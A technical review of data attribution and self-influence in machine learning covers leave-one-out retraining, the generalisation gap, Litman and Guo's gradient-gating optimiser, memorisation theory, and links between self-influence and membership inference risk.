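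*MathaMAGICal* reports that almost 45% of the scores overflowed when MAGIC was applied to a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it was carried backward through training. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{59}$ over the whole run, and a standard 32-bit number can't exceed about $10^{38}$. Limiting the gradient's size made every score finite, but the rank correlation with retraining was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

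The same method worked well over short periods. In a model with 152 million weights, the researchers started from four checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps from each, and predicted the effect of removing data from those steps. The median rank correlation was at least 0.86 for all four and at least 0.99 for three. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to $-0.08$ when the period was lengthened to 400 steps. Those runs also used smaller batches, so the length may not be the only cause.

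The study also shows why adding up individual scores can fail. Worked arithmetic examples were about twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of text blocks as in the data overall, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up their scores would therefore predict that removing all of them has little effect. But when the researchers removed them from eight passes over the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The scores covered only 100 steps, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but the local estimates clearly could not predict the effect of removing a whole category.

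### Are poor leave-one-out results only noise?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". In their view, training draws a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and an attribution method should predict how this distribution changes when the data change. On this view, a poor score with one retrained model per example is weak evidence against the method.

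One experiment used a path derivative to predict how removing a single training example would change the output at a query of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. With one seed, the predictions had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. The correlation rose as more seeds were averaged, approaching 0.9 with several hundred. The original and retrained networks used different seeds, so this result concerns the average effect over independent runs, as does the identity for the expected gap.

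They also use their convergence theorem to defend replacing the path derivative with the endpoint formula, which takes less computation, when a network has nearly converged. But both estimates are linear, so they can agree with each other and still differ from the result of retraining.

Noise partly explains why the predictions are poor, but there is good evidence that other factors contribute. Deng and colleagues reused the same batches, which removes nearly all the noise between seeds, and still found a correlation of only 0.09 for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence differences that Bae and colleagues found in 2022 are also systematic, so averaging over more seeds would not remove them.

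The failure of MAGIC over a full run is weaker evidence because the researchers tested only 12 subsets for each seed. Two unrelated rankings of 12 items would show a correlation of 0.22 or more in either direction about half the time, so the test cannot rule out moderate agreement. The favourable result for single examples comes from a network trained for only 580 steps. We don't know whether a few hundred seeds would be enough for a large language model, where one example is usually a much smaller share of the data.

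The distributional view also reveals an effect that average outputs miss. For half the squared error, the expected loss over seeds is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[f]-y\big)^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Removing an example can raise the expected loss by making the output vary more between runs, even if the average output stays the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such an example in a simple regression problem. For networks trained on concrete data and handwritten digits, they ranked random groups of examples twice, by their effect on the output's average and by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups for the concrete data and 11% for the digits. In their tests, only the full path derivative predicted the changes in variance reasonably well.

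### From test points to the generalisation gap

Some tests remove one example and others remove many, and nearly all measure the effect on points outside the training set.

| Test | What they removed | How they retrained | What they measured | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, 2022 | One example | To convergence, from the start or the final weights | Test loss | Good for logistic regression, poor for networks |
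| Deng and colleagues | One example from one step | Same batches | Validation loss | 0.09 to 0.84 with the AdamW formula |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | One example | New seeds, averaged over hundreds | Output at a query | Close to 0.9 |
| Bae and colleagues, 2024 | Random halves of the data | Several seeds | Loss, error or margin on test points | SOURCE best on most tasks |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Random 1% | Same seed | Test loss | 0.96 to 0.97 |
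| *MathaMAGICal* | Random subsets | Same starting point | Loss on held-out problems | At least 0.86 over 100 steps, about 0.2 over a full run |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | All sentences with a property | New data order | Properties of the top-ranked sentences | 26% to 86% at best |

The generalisation gap depends on how much an example's own loss changes when it is removed from training. A method that accurately predicts changes in loss on test points may not predict this change accurately. In the earlier model with a separate weight for every input, removing an example does not affect any other input. The path derivative correctly gives zero for every new example, but after long training it misses almost all of the 0.5 rise in the removed example's own loss.

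Self-influence should be easier to measure than the effects in most of these tests. If a network has memorised a wrong label, removing that example probably changes the loss on it by more than the loss varies between seeds, so a few retrained networks may be enough. But linear estimates are least accurate for such large changes.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap either, because the gap is an average of effects and depends on their size. Suppose every example in a linear regression has a leverage of 0.5. The endpoint formula then ranks the examples perfectly by self-influence but estimates each effect, and therefore their average, at a third of its true value. Ilyas and Engstrom's results are encouraging because their predictions were nearly the right size, but they too measured only test losses.

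Computing self-influences with MAGIC is also slow, because every training example is its own query and one query takes longer than training the network. With 50,000 training images at 15 minutes each, this would take about 520 days on one processor. Retraining the network 50,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, would take between 100 and 175 days and give the exact effects for that seed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the computing time for many queries by treating the influences on all of them as one matrix to recover. If we want only the average self-influence, the random-sign estimate of the trace needs one backward pass for each set of signs, however many examples there are.

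## Estimating and reducing the gap from training data alone

To estimate the expected gap, we need only the average self-influence, not the value for each example. Let $C=\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top$ be the average outer product of the example gradients at the final weights. Each endpoint self-influence is $\frac1n g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, so the average is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathcal I_{ii}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C).$$

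Statisticians have used this quantity since the 1970s. Takeuchi's information criterion (1976) ranks models by their negative log-likelihood on the training data plus this quantity.

### Takeuchi's correction

The usual derivation compares the trained weights with $w^*$, the weights with the lowest population risk, rather than removing examples. Over random training sets, the training gradient at $w^*$ has mean zero and covariance $C/n$. Training therefore ends at about $w^*+\delta$, where $\delta=-H^{-1}\nabla L_S(w^*)$. This shift raises the population risk by $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$ and lowers the training loss by the same amount. Each change averages $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C)/2n$, so the expected gap is their sum, $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C)/n$.

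If the model describes the data correctly, $C$ equals $H$ at $w^*$ and the trace is the number of weights, $p$. The gap is then $p/n$, which is the correction in Akaike's older criterion. Takeuchi's version also works when the noise model is wrong. For example, half the squared error is the negative log-likelihood for noise of variance 1, up to a constant. If the labels have noise of variance 4, then $C=4H$ and the gap is $4p/n$, four times Akaike's correction.

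In practice we have to calculate $C$ from the training examples, and their gradients are too small if the model has fitted the noise. This is why, in the earlier regression of pure noise, the estimate was close to the gap with 1,000 examples but zero with 18, where the model fitted every label. Takeuchi's correction is therefore least useful for networks that memorise their training data.

### Stopping early reduces the number of effective weights

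The path derivative gives a correction for runs that stop early. If we hold the total example weight fixed and treat the curvature and gradients as constant during training, the correction becomes

$$\frac1{n-1}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H^{-1}(I-e^{-HT})\,\Sigma\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the example gradients. Using the covariance instead of $C$ matters because the average gradient is not yet zero when training stops early.

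When $\Sigma=H$, a direction with curvature $\kappa$ counts as $1-e^{-\kappa T}$ of a weight. Suppose a model has 20 weights, ten with curvature 1 and ten with curvature 0.01, and we train it for $T=10$. Each of the first ten counts as almost a whole weight, and each of the others counts as 0.095. The model therefore has about 11 effective weights, and with 1,000 examples its gap is 0.011, compared with 0.020 if all 20 weights counted fully. In linear regression this count is exact if the inputs stay fixed and we redraw only the labels.

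In a real network, the curvature and gradients change, and the full self-influence matrix accounts for this. Litman and Guo write in their abstract that their population-risk objective is exact and needs no validation data. The averaged identity is exact, but the estimate from the centred trace is not, and it was close to zero for the memorising model. In their experiments, they neither compare the trace with a measured gap nor retrain a network after replacing an example to check the full-run identity.

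Amir proves that the same training run can generalise well under one distribution of test examples and fail under another, so an estimate from the training data can be right only for new examples from the same distribution as the training set.

### Leave-one-out errors from a single fit

We can avoid the linear approximation altogether in models where the exact leave-one-out error has a formula. One such model is a network whose tangent kernel stays fixed. If its outputs start at zero and training continues until it fits every label, its error on example $i$ after removal has size

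$$\left|\frac{[K_{SS}^{-1}y]_i}{[K_{SS}^{-1}]_{ii}}\right|.$$

For two examples with labels 1 and 3, and a kernel matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the formula gives errors of 0.5 and 2.5. Fitting each example alone confirms this. The model fitted to the example with label 3 outputs 1.5 at the other example, which is 0.5 away from its label of 1. The model fitted to the example with label 1 outputs 0.5 at the other example, which is 2.5 away from its label of 3.

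This formula works in the case where Takeuchi's correction is zero. For the regression with 18 examples, it gives the true average effect of removing an example, which is only half the gap.

Bachmann and colleagues use the tangent kernel in this way in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022). They derive formulas for the leave-one-out loss and accuracy of deep models with a fixed kernel, and find that these track the models' generalisation in a variety of settings. The formulas do not cover networks whose kernels change during training.

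Even in linear regression, the shortcut $e_i/(1-h_i)$ is not exact when training stops early. It relies on the fact that, at the minimum, putting the removed example back with the model's prediction as its label does not change the fit. When training stops early, the fit does change, because the extra example affects how fast training proceeds. Generalised cross-validation, a common simplification that replaces every leverage with the average, has the same problem.

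The error appears after a single gradient step. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with 500 independent standard normal inputs and a label that is pure noise with variance 1. After one step of size 0.5 from zero weights on half the mean squared error, the output at $x_i$ is about $0.25y_i$ plus a contribution with variance 0.125 from the other examples.

| Quantity | Average squared error |
|---|---|
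| Training error | 0.69 |
| True risk | 1.13 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.13 |
| Generalised cross-validation | 1.22 |

The training residual is $0.75y_i$ minus the contribution from the other examples. Generalised cross-validation divides this residual by 0.75, which restores the coefficient of $y_i$ to 1 but also raises the variance of the other examples' contribution from 0.125 to 0.22. Real leave-one-out training removes only the example's own contribution and gives the right answer.

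In *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024), Patil, Wu and Tibshirani study least squares with many inputs. They prove that leave-one-out error converges to the true risk of early-stopped gradient descent at every point along the training run, while generalised cross-validation in general does not, even when the true relationship is linear. Their result is good evidence that following the run matters for estimation as well as for attributing predictions to examples.

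For general networks, *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian principles to derive how a model responds to changes in its training data. Linear regression shows why a Bayesian approach is natural here. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the output at $x_i$ is $h_i$ times the noise variance. To first order, removing the example changes that output by $h_ie_i$, the product of the model's error and its uncertainty relative to the noise. Nickl and colleagues report that sensitivities computed during training predict performance on test data well. This could help in deciding when to stop training, because an estimate used for that only has to reach its minimum at the right time.

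### From estimating the gap to changing the step

The goal should be a lower population risk rather than a small gap, because even an untrained model has an expected gap of zero. Litman and Guo derive a rule that aims to lower the population risk at every step.

They apply the leave-one-out idea to a minibatch of $b$ examples. Hold out example $a$ and take a step of size $\eta$ using the average gradient of the other $b-1$. To first order, the loss on $a$ falls by $\eta$ times the product of its gradient with that average. Now average over all choices of $a$. For weight $k$, let $\mu_k$ be the mean gradient over the batch and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance, computed by dividing by $b$. The average fall in held-out loss is $\eta\sum_k A_k$, where

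$$A_k=\frac1{b(b-1)}\sum_{a\ne c}g_{a,k}\,g_{c,k}=\mu_k^2-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}.$$

The sum contains only products of gradients from different examples, so $A_k$ measures how consistently those gradients push weight $k$ in the same direction. Ordinary training also benefits from the product of each example's gradient with itself, which is always positive. If we can shrink or skip each weight's update separately, the total over all weights is largest when we fully update every weight with $A_k>0$ and skip the rest. We therefore update a weight only if $\mu_k^2>\sigma_k^2/(b-1)$.

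Here is a batch of four examples and a model with two weights.

| | Gradients | $\mu_k^2$ | $\sigma_k^2/(b-1)$ | $A_k$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 3.83 | Update |
| Weight 2 | 6, −2, −2, 0 | 0.25 | 3.58 | −3.33 | Skip |

The gradients for weight 1 have the same sign on all four examples. The mean gradient for weight 2 is positive only because of the first example, which might have a wrong label. An ordinary step on weight 2 would reduce the training loss slightly. But if we hold out the first example, a step on the other three moves weight 2 in the opposite direction and raises the loss on the first example.

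The practical version adds one stored number per weight to AdamW:

1. Compute the batch gradient $g$.
2. Update a running average $s$ of the squared difference between $g$ and the previous average gradient. This estimates the variance of the batch gradient.
3. Update AdamW's usual running averages, including the average gradient $m$.
4. For each weight, compute $d=\max(m^2-\alpha s,\,0)$ and the gate $q=d/(d+\lambda s+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.
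5. Multiply AdamW's gradient step by $q$, then apply weight decay as usual.

With $s=1$ and $\alpha=\lambda=1$, the gate is 0.75 when $m^2=4$ and zero when $m^2=0.5$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 1 when every batch is new and $b/(n-b)$ when training repeatedly uses the same $n$ examples.

Comparing a gradient's mean with its variance is an older idea. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (2020) defined the gradient signal-to-noise ratio of a weight as its squared mean gradient divided by the variance across examples, and related a larger ratio during training to a smaller generalisation gap. We can see the connection by taking one step with the average gradient of $b$ fresh examples. If a weight's true mean gradient is $G$ and its variance is $v$, the expected first-order fall in training loss is proportional to $G^2+v/b$, while the fall in population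 risk is proportional to $G^2$. When $G^2/v$ equals $1/b$, which is about where Litman and Guo's cutoff lies, the expected fall in population risk is half the expected fall in training loss.

*Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) notes that the 2020 work gave no clear way to increase the ratio. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) reports that researchers have since used the ratio to compare network designs and to guide the training of small models by large ones, among other things, but describes the subject as still underexplored. Litman and Guo note that earlier work already scaled updates by a signal-to-noise ratio, but with a gate that never closes completely. They contribute the leave-one-out derivation and the cutoff that follows from it.

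### Does the theory justify skipping weights?

The derivation has a flaw. The average of $A_k$ over fresh batches is $G_k^2$, the square of the true mean gradient, which cannot be negative. To first order, updating a weight therefore never raises the population risk on average, however noisy its gradient is. A negative $A_k$ on one batch is due to chance. The held-out argument also requires the held-out example to have no effect on the step, but the rule uses the whole batch, including that example, to decide which weights to skip. This is the same mistake as choosing a learning rate with the full training set and keeping it fixed during leave-one-out retraining.

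A second-order calculation gives a better reason to skip noisy weights. If a weight has curvature $\kappa$, a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the expected population risk by

$$-\eta G^2+\frac{\eta^2\kappa}{2}\Big(G^2+\frac vb\Big).$$

The last term includes the cost of the noise. For $\eta\kappa<2$, the step helps only if $G^2$ is greater than $v/b$ multiplied by $\eta\kappa/(2-\eta\kappa)$.

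| $\eta\kappa$ | Smallest useful $G^2$, as a multiple of $v/b$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 |

Litman and Guo's cutoff corresponds to $\eta\kappa=1$, where a single step would reach the minimum along that weight if there were no noise. With smaller steps, their rule skips many updates that would have helped. The best cutoff depends on the step size and the curvature, which their rule leaves out.

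The running averages also change the rule. Suppose a weight's gradient has a true mean of zero and normally distributed noise, and AdamW averages gradients with its usual decay rate of 0.9. Averaging reduces the noise in $m$, but $s$ still measures the noise of a single batch. We can compare how often the gate opens for such a weight, using batches of 100.

| Version of the rule | Share of steps in which the gate opens |
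|---|---|
| Derived rule, one batch at a time | 32% |
| Algorithm with $\alpha=1$ | Less than 0.001% |
| Algorithm with $\alpha=b/(n-b)$ and $n=10{,}000$ | 65% |

The algorithm can therefore be far stricter or far more lenient than the rule it implements, depending on $\alpha$.

A strict gate can prevent memorisation. If only one example in a batch has a nonzero gradient for a weight, no other example can agree with it, so $A_k$ is exactly zero. For example, with gradients of 8, 0, 0 and 0, both $\mu_k^2$ and $\sigma_k^2/(b-1)$ equal 4. In the earlier model with a separate weight for every input, the derived rule would never update any weight, so the model would not memorise any random labels.

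The same strictness stops a model from learning rare patterns. Suppose a real pattern occurs in one of every 1,000 examples and has its own weight. With batches of 100, an example with the pattern will be the only such example in its batch about 91% of the time, and the derived rule then ignores it. The algorithm with $\alpha=1$ is stricter, because a pattern has to occur in more than about one in every $b$ examples to keep the gate open.

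### Repeated passes over the same data

The one-step argument relies on each batch being independent of what the model has learned so far. This is true when every example is new. On a second pass, the held-out example has already affected the weights, and leaving it out of the current step does not undo that effect.

Suppose we train a model that outputs one number on 100 fair coin flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and 60 of the flips happen to be heads. The output is now 0.5, the correct value. The average gradient over the training set is $-0.1$ and its variance is 0.24. The squared mean, 0.01, exceeds the cutoff of $0.24/99 \approx 0.0024$, so the rule updates the output towards 0.6. The examples agree with one another only by coincidence. Fresh flips would soon cancel the excess of heads, but each pass over the same flips repeats it.

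Litman and Guo acknowledge that repeated passes break the assumption. They bound the resulting error by a constant times the total variation distance between the distributions of a repeated batch and a fresh one. If the data are continuous and the training history includes the examples themselves, this bound is uninformative on the second pass, because a fresh batch would almost certainly contain no example seen before and the distance therefore reaches its maximum of 1.

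In the modular-division task below, the training set has only about 2,300 examples, so even batches of two would go through it five times in 5,950 steps. Any benefit in that task therefore comes from using the rule outside the conditions assumed in its derivation.

### The experiments

The first task is division modulo 97, a standard test for grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it does well on new examples. Litman and Guo trained a two-layer transformer on a quarter of the problems and measured its accuracy on the rest.

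In the second task, a physics-informed network learned to solve a differential equation for a wave moving at constant speed. It was trained to satisfy the equation and to match noisy measurements of the wave's initial shape. Litman and Guo compared its output with the exact solution across three random seeds and several AdamW learning rates.

The third task was to fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights, on pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. The marks were swapped in 30% of the training pairs but not in the test pairs, and the experiment again used three seeds.

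| Task | Measure | AdamW | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular division | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Physics-informed network | Iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Preference tuning | Final accuracy on clean pairs | 0.566 | 0.641 |
| Preference tuning | Average drift from the original model's rewards | 0.41 | 0.14 |

In two other tasks, predicting a chaotic system from noisy measurements and removing noise from images, AdamW first improved, then got worse as it began to fit the noise. The gated version did not get worse in this way.

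These large improvements fit the idea that the gate suppresses noise, but the gate also lowers the effective learning rate, because it can only shrink AdamW's gradient steps. It leaves weight decay at full strength, so weight decay becomes stronger relative to the gradient steps. If the gate averages 0.2, for example, their ratio rises fivefold. Both changes could affect the result on modular division. Amir lists weight decay among the proposed explanations of grokking, and also constructs examples with a fixed kernel in which the delay comes entirely from some directions learning faster than others. A change in relative speeds could therefore shorten the delay without any estimate of population risk. Litman and Guo used the same learning rate and weight decay with and without the gate. Separating these effects would require comparing the gate with AdamW at several values of each.

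The physics task has a better baseline, because the AdamW result in the table is the best of four learning rates. Without warm-up, the gated version needed 2,500 iterations instead of 1,400, so more than half of the reduction in iterations depended on the warm-up. Its lowest error was 0.249 with warm-up and 0.298 without, the latter close to AdamW's 0.309.

In preference tuning, smaller steps alone would keep the model closer to where it started, so the lower drift is weak evidence for the theory. The gated model's higher accuracy is more convincing. It also held an accuracy of at least 0.54 from step 75 onwards, while AdamW did so only from step 225. This would be surprising if the gate only slowed training.

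A similar optimiser shows that smaller steps can have a large effect. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (Koyun, 2026) adds to AdamW a gate that shrinks a weight's update when the sign of the weight's gradient keeps changing. Koyun tested it on CIFAR-10 image classification, with clean labels and with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Koyun also tried a version that rescales the gates so that they average 1 within each block of weights.

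| Optimiser | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 40% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 82.1% | 73.6% |
| Gate that only shrinks updates | 79.1% | 70.1% |
| Gate with average kept at 1 | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| Plain gradient steps with momentum | 86.6% | 78.4% |

At the same learning rate, the shrinking gate did worse than AdamW even with noisy labels, where one might expect it to help most. The rescaled gate did slightly better than AdamW, but plain gradient steps with momentum, which had their own tuned learning rate, did better than all three. Koyun's gate uses a different measure of noise, so this is not a replication of Litman and Guo's experiments. Still, a rescaled version of their gate seems worth testing, because it would show how much of the effect comes from choosing between weights and how much from taking smaller steps.

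No independent replication of Litman and Guo's results seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although their code is public. A Hacker News commenter suspects that gradients in ordinary training may have too little noise for the gate to change much, and that this could explain the unusual choice of tasks. *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a reading note on the theory, asks whether the gains would carry over to large-scale pretraining. It also concludes that the rule makes a validation set unnecessary, which seems premature because someone still has to choose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the learning rate, and the only evidence that the rule works comes from held-out data.

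## What a large self-influence says about an example

Litman and Guo's gate can stop a model from memorising a wrong label or learning a rare pattern, because in both cases no other example in the batch supports the update. Self-influence does not separate these cases either, because it is large for both. Yet learning the rare pattern improves the model, while memorising the wrong label can make it worse.

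### Two photographs with the same self-influence

Suppose a model that names birds is trained on 10,000 photographs and fits every label. One of them is the only photograph of a rare species, which makes up 0.005% of new photographs. The model names every new bird of that species correctly if it trained on this photograph, and none if it didn't. Another training photograph shows a common species but has the wrong label. The model gives that photograph the wrong label only if it trained on it, and it then makes the same mistake on very similar photographs, which also make up 0.005% of new photographs.

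If an error counts as a loss of 1, removing either photograph raises the loss on that photograph from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of including each one, with the training loss always measured on all 10,000 photographs.

| | Only photograph of a rare species | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1 | 1 |
| Change in training loss | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Change in population risk | −0.00005 | +0.00005 |
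| Change in generalisation gap | +0.00005 | +0.00015 |

Both photographs widen the gap, but only the mislabelled one does harm. The rare bird widens it because the model improves more on the training set than on new photographs. If the species made up more than one photograph in 10,000, including the only photograph of it in this training set would narrow the gap for this set, although that photograph's self-influence would still be 1. The averaged identity would still hold, because the average also includes training sets with no photograph of the species.

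To tell the photographs apart, we need to know how each one affects other points. These effects are the off-diagonal entries in its column of the self-influence matrix. The rows for the training set are not enough, because at a minimum of the training loss a column's off-diagonal entries in those rows add up to minus the example's self-influence, whether the example is helpful or harmful. The training set also contains no other bird of the rare species. We therefore have to add rows for new examples, which Litman and Guo's formula allows.

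The three-number model shows why. Reducing the weight of the 9 lowers the fitted value, 5, at a rate of $4/3$. If the population mean is 8, this raises the population risk at a rate of 4, so the 9 was improving the fit to the population. If the population mean is 3 and the 9 is a misprint, the same reduction in weight lowers the risk at a rate of 2.67. The training set and its matrix are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two.

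### Memorisation is self-influence measured by accuracy

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how far a learner memorises the label of example $i$:

$$\operatorname{mem}_i=\Pr[\text{correct on }z_i\text{ after training on }S]-\Pr[\text{correct on }z_i\text{ after training on }S_{-i}].$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Since the expected loss is the probability of an error, the score is exactly the removal effect on the example's own loss. Its average is therefore the expected gap, apart from the correction for training on $n-1$ examples. (Feldman's paper prints this lemma with the sign reversed.)

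Feldman's main argument is that a good learner sometimes has to memorise. Suppose the population consists of many types, most of them rare, and the learner cannot predict a type's label without seeing an example. When a type appears once in the training set, the learner cannot tell whether it makes up about $1/n$ of the population, and is worth learning, or far less. Its expected frequency, given that it appeared once, is

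$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. Each such example that the learner fails to fit adds $\tau_1$ to its expected error. With 50,000 examples, 50,000 types and frequencies proportional to one over their rank, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type, and Feldman puts the cost of not fitting them at roughly 7 percentage points.

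Even when some labels are wrong, memorising the label of a type seen once is the best policy, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The learner will therefore memorise some wrong labels, because it cannot tell which ones are wrong. For a common type, the other examples show the correct label, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. The theory depends on the learner being unable to guess one type's label from another's, and according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how well such settings represent typical datasets.

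### What removing memorised images did to accuracy

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained on random 70% subsets of the data, with 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each run leaves out many examples, so the same runs can be used to score every example. The score for example $i$ is the accuracy on $i$ among models trained with it, minus the accuracy among models trained without it.

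About 32% of ImageNet training images had self-influence scores of at least 0.3. These memorised images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled pictures, yet removing them lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random images did (about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6).

Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, as the theory predicts for rare types. However, the strongest effects, above 40 points, almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so a test set without such overlaps would probably show a smaller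 benefit.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports an apparently opposite result for ImageNet, where removing the images with the lowest self-influence hurt accuracy more than removing those with the highest. The study used an approximate influence function instead of retraining on subsets, so it may have ranked different images at the top. Removing images in groups also affects the result, because a typical image has low self-influence only while similar images remain to replace it. Removing a group of examples can therefore hurt accuracy even if each one has low self-influence.

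### The effect of including one document

Researchers usually measure memorisation in language models by the loss on a text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, in the original data order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to replace some of the original training text. They then compared the resulting model with the published one.

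For the 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once, inclusion lowered the loss by 0.0221 nats per token, raising the probability the model gave each token by about 2.2%. The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The partners also improved, because the model had trained on similar documents. For scientific papers, the partners improved by 0.0421 nats, while inclusion itself added only 0.0232, so the combined off-diagonal effects of the inserted documents were larger than a typical paper's self-influence. Without the partners for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken much of this shared effect for memorisation.

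The timing of a single exposure made little difference to its final effect, because earlier exposures had larger immediate effects but lost more of them, and the two trends nearly cancelled. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps had an immediate effect of 0.084 nats, of which at most 21% remained at the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the immediate effect was only 0.022 nats because the learning rate was lower, but 82% of it remained.

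In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed a single row of one batch while training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch, repeating this for three passages and eight random seeds. Fifty steps after the change, models that had seen either of the two ordinary prose passages predicted it about 0.04 nats better than models that had seen the other. After 9,536 steps, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage. For one of them, however, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.079 nats, so it might have missed an effect that had not faded at all.

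Repeating an example increases the effect of removing all its copies together, but reduces the effect of removing only one, because the others remain. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the effect of inserting a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of removing one copy while others remain, using 1,000 language models, each fine-tuned on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Some records had four near-duplicates, made by changing one token of the answer.

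| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (BLEU score) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, yet the models reproduced their answers much more closely. The off-diagonal entries explain the difference. For one such record, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four near-duplicates.

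Self-influence can also overstate how much of a text the model has memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the loss on a text left out of training first falls, as the model learns the language, and then rises, as it memorises other texts. Comparing final losses counts this later rise as part of the text's self-influence. The study therefore proposes a stricter measure, which compares the training loss with the lowest loss the text reaches when left out.

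### Why a strong effect exposes a record

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a record was in the training set. If including a medical record greatly lowers the model's loss on it, an unusually low loss is evidence that the model trained on that record. The attacker also needs to know how much the loss varies between training runs. If the loss follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the record is included, the attack's success depends on the distance between the two average losses.

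| Distance in standard deviations | Chance of ranking a member above a non-member | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 3% |
| 1 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |

In linear regression, this distance has a simple relation to self-influence. Dorseuil and colleagues show that for large training sets, the error on a fixed example after removal is centred on $\varepsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\bar h/(n-p)}$. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the label's distance from the true regression line and $\bar h$ is the example's leverage relative to the population; $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Including the example multiplies this error by $(n-p)/(n-p+\bar h)$. When $\bar h$ is much smaller than $n-p$, the distance between the average errors, in standard deviations, is approximately

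$$d=\frac{|\varepsilon|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\bar h}{n-p}}.$$

The formula for the average removal effect, $2\varepsilon^2\bar h/(n-p)$, therefore equals $2\sigma^2d^2$. For a given noise level, the examples with the largest expected self-influence are also the most exposed. If $\bar h/(n-p)=0.01$, a label three noise standard deviations from the line gives $d=0.3$, and a label ten standard deviations away gives $d=1$. Either a wrong label or an unusual patient can produce such values.

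For networks, Dorseuil and colleagues computed a similar score from the last layer of a single trained model. They compared its ranking with that of LiRA, an attack that used 200 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data. The next table shows how many of the 1% of examples most exposed under LiRA are also among the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing examples at random would find 5% of them.

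| Dataset and model | Training loss alone | Newton-step score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% |
| House prices, multilayer network | 52% | 75% |
| Blood-cell images, pretrained features | 74% | 90% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned BERT | 28% | 29% |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layer trained | 11% | 8% |

Computing the score is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the reference models. The score is clearly better than the training loss in the first four rows, but it offers no real advantage in the film-review tests.

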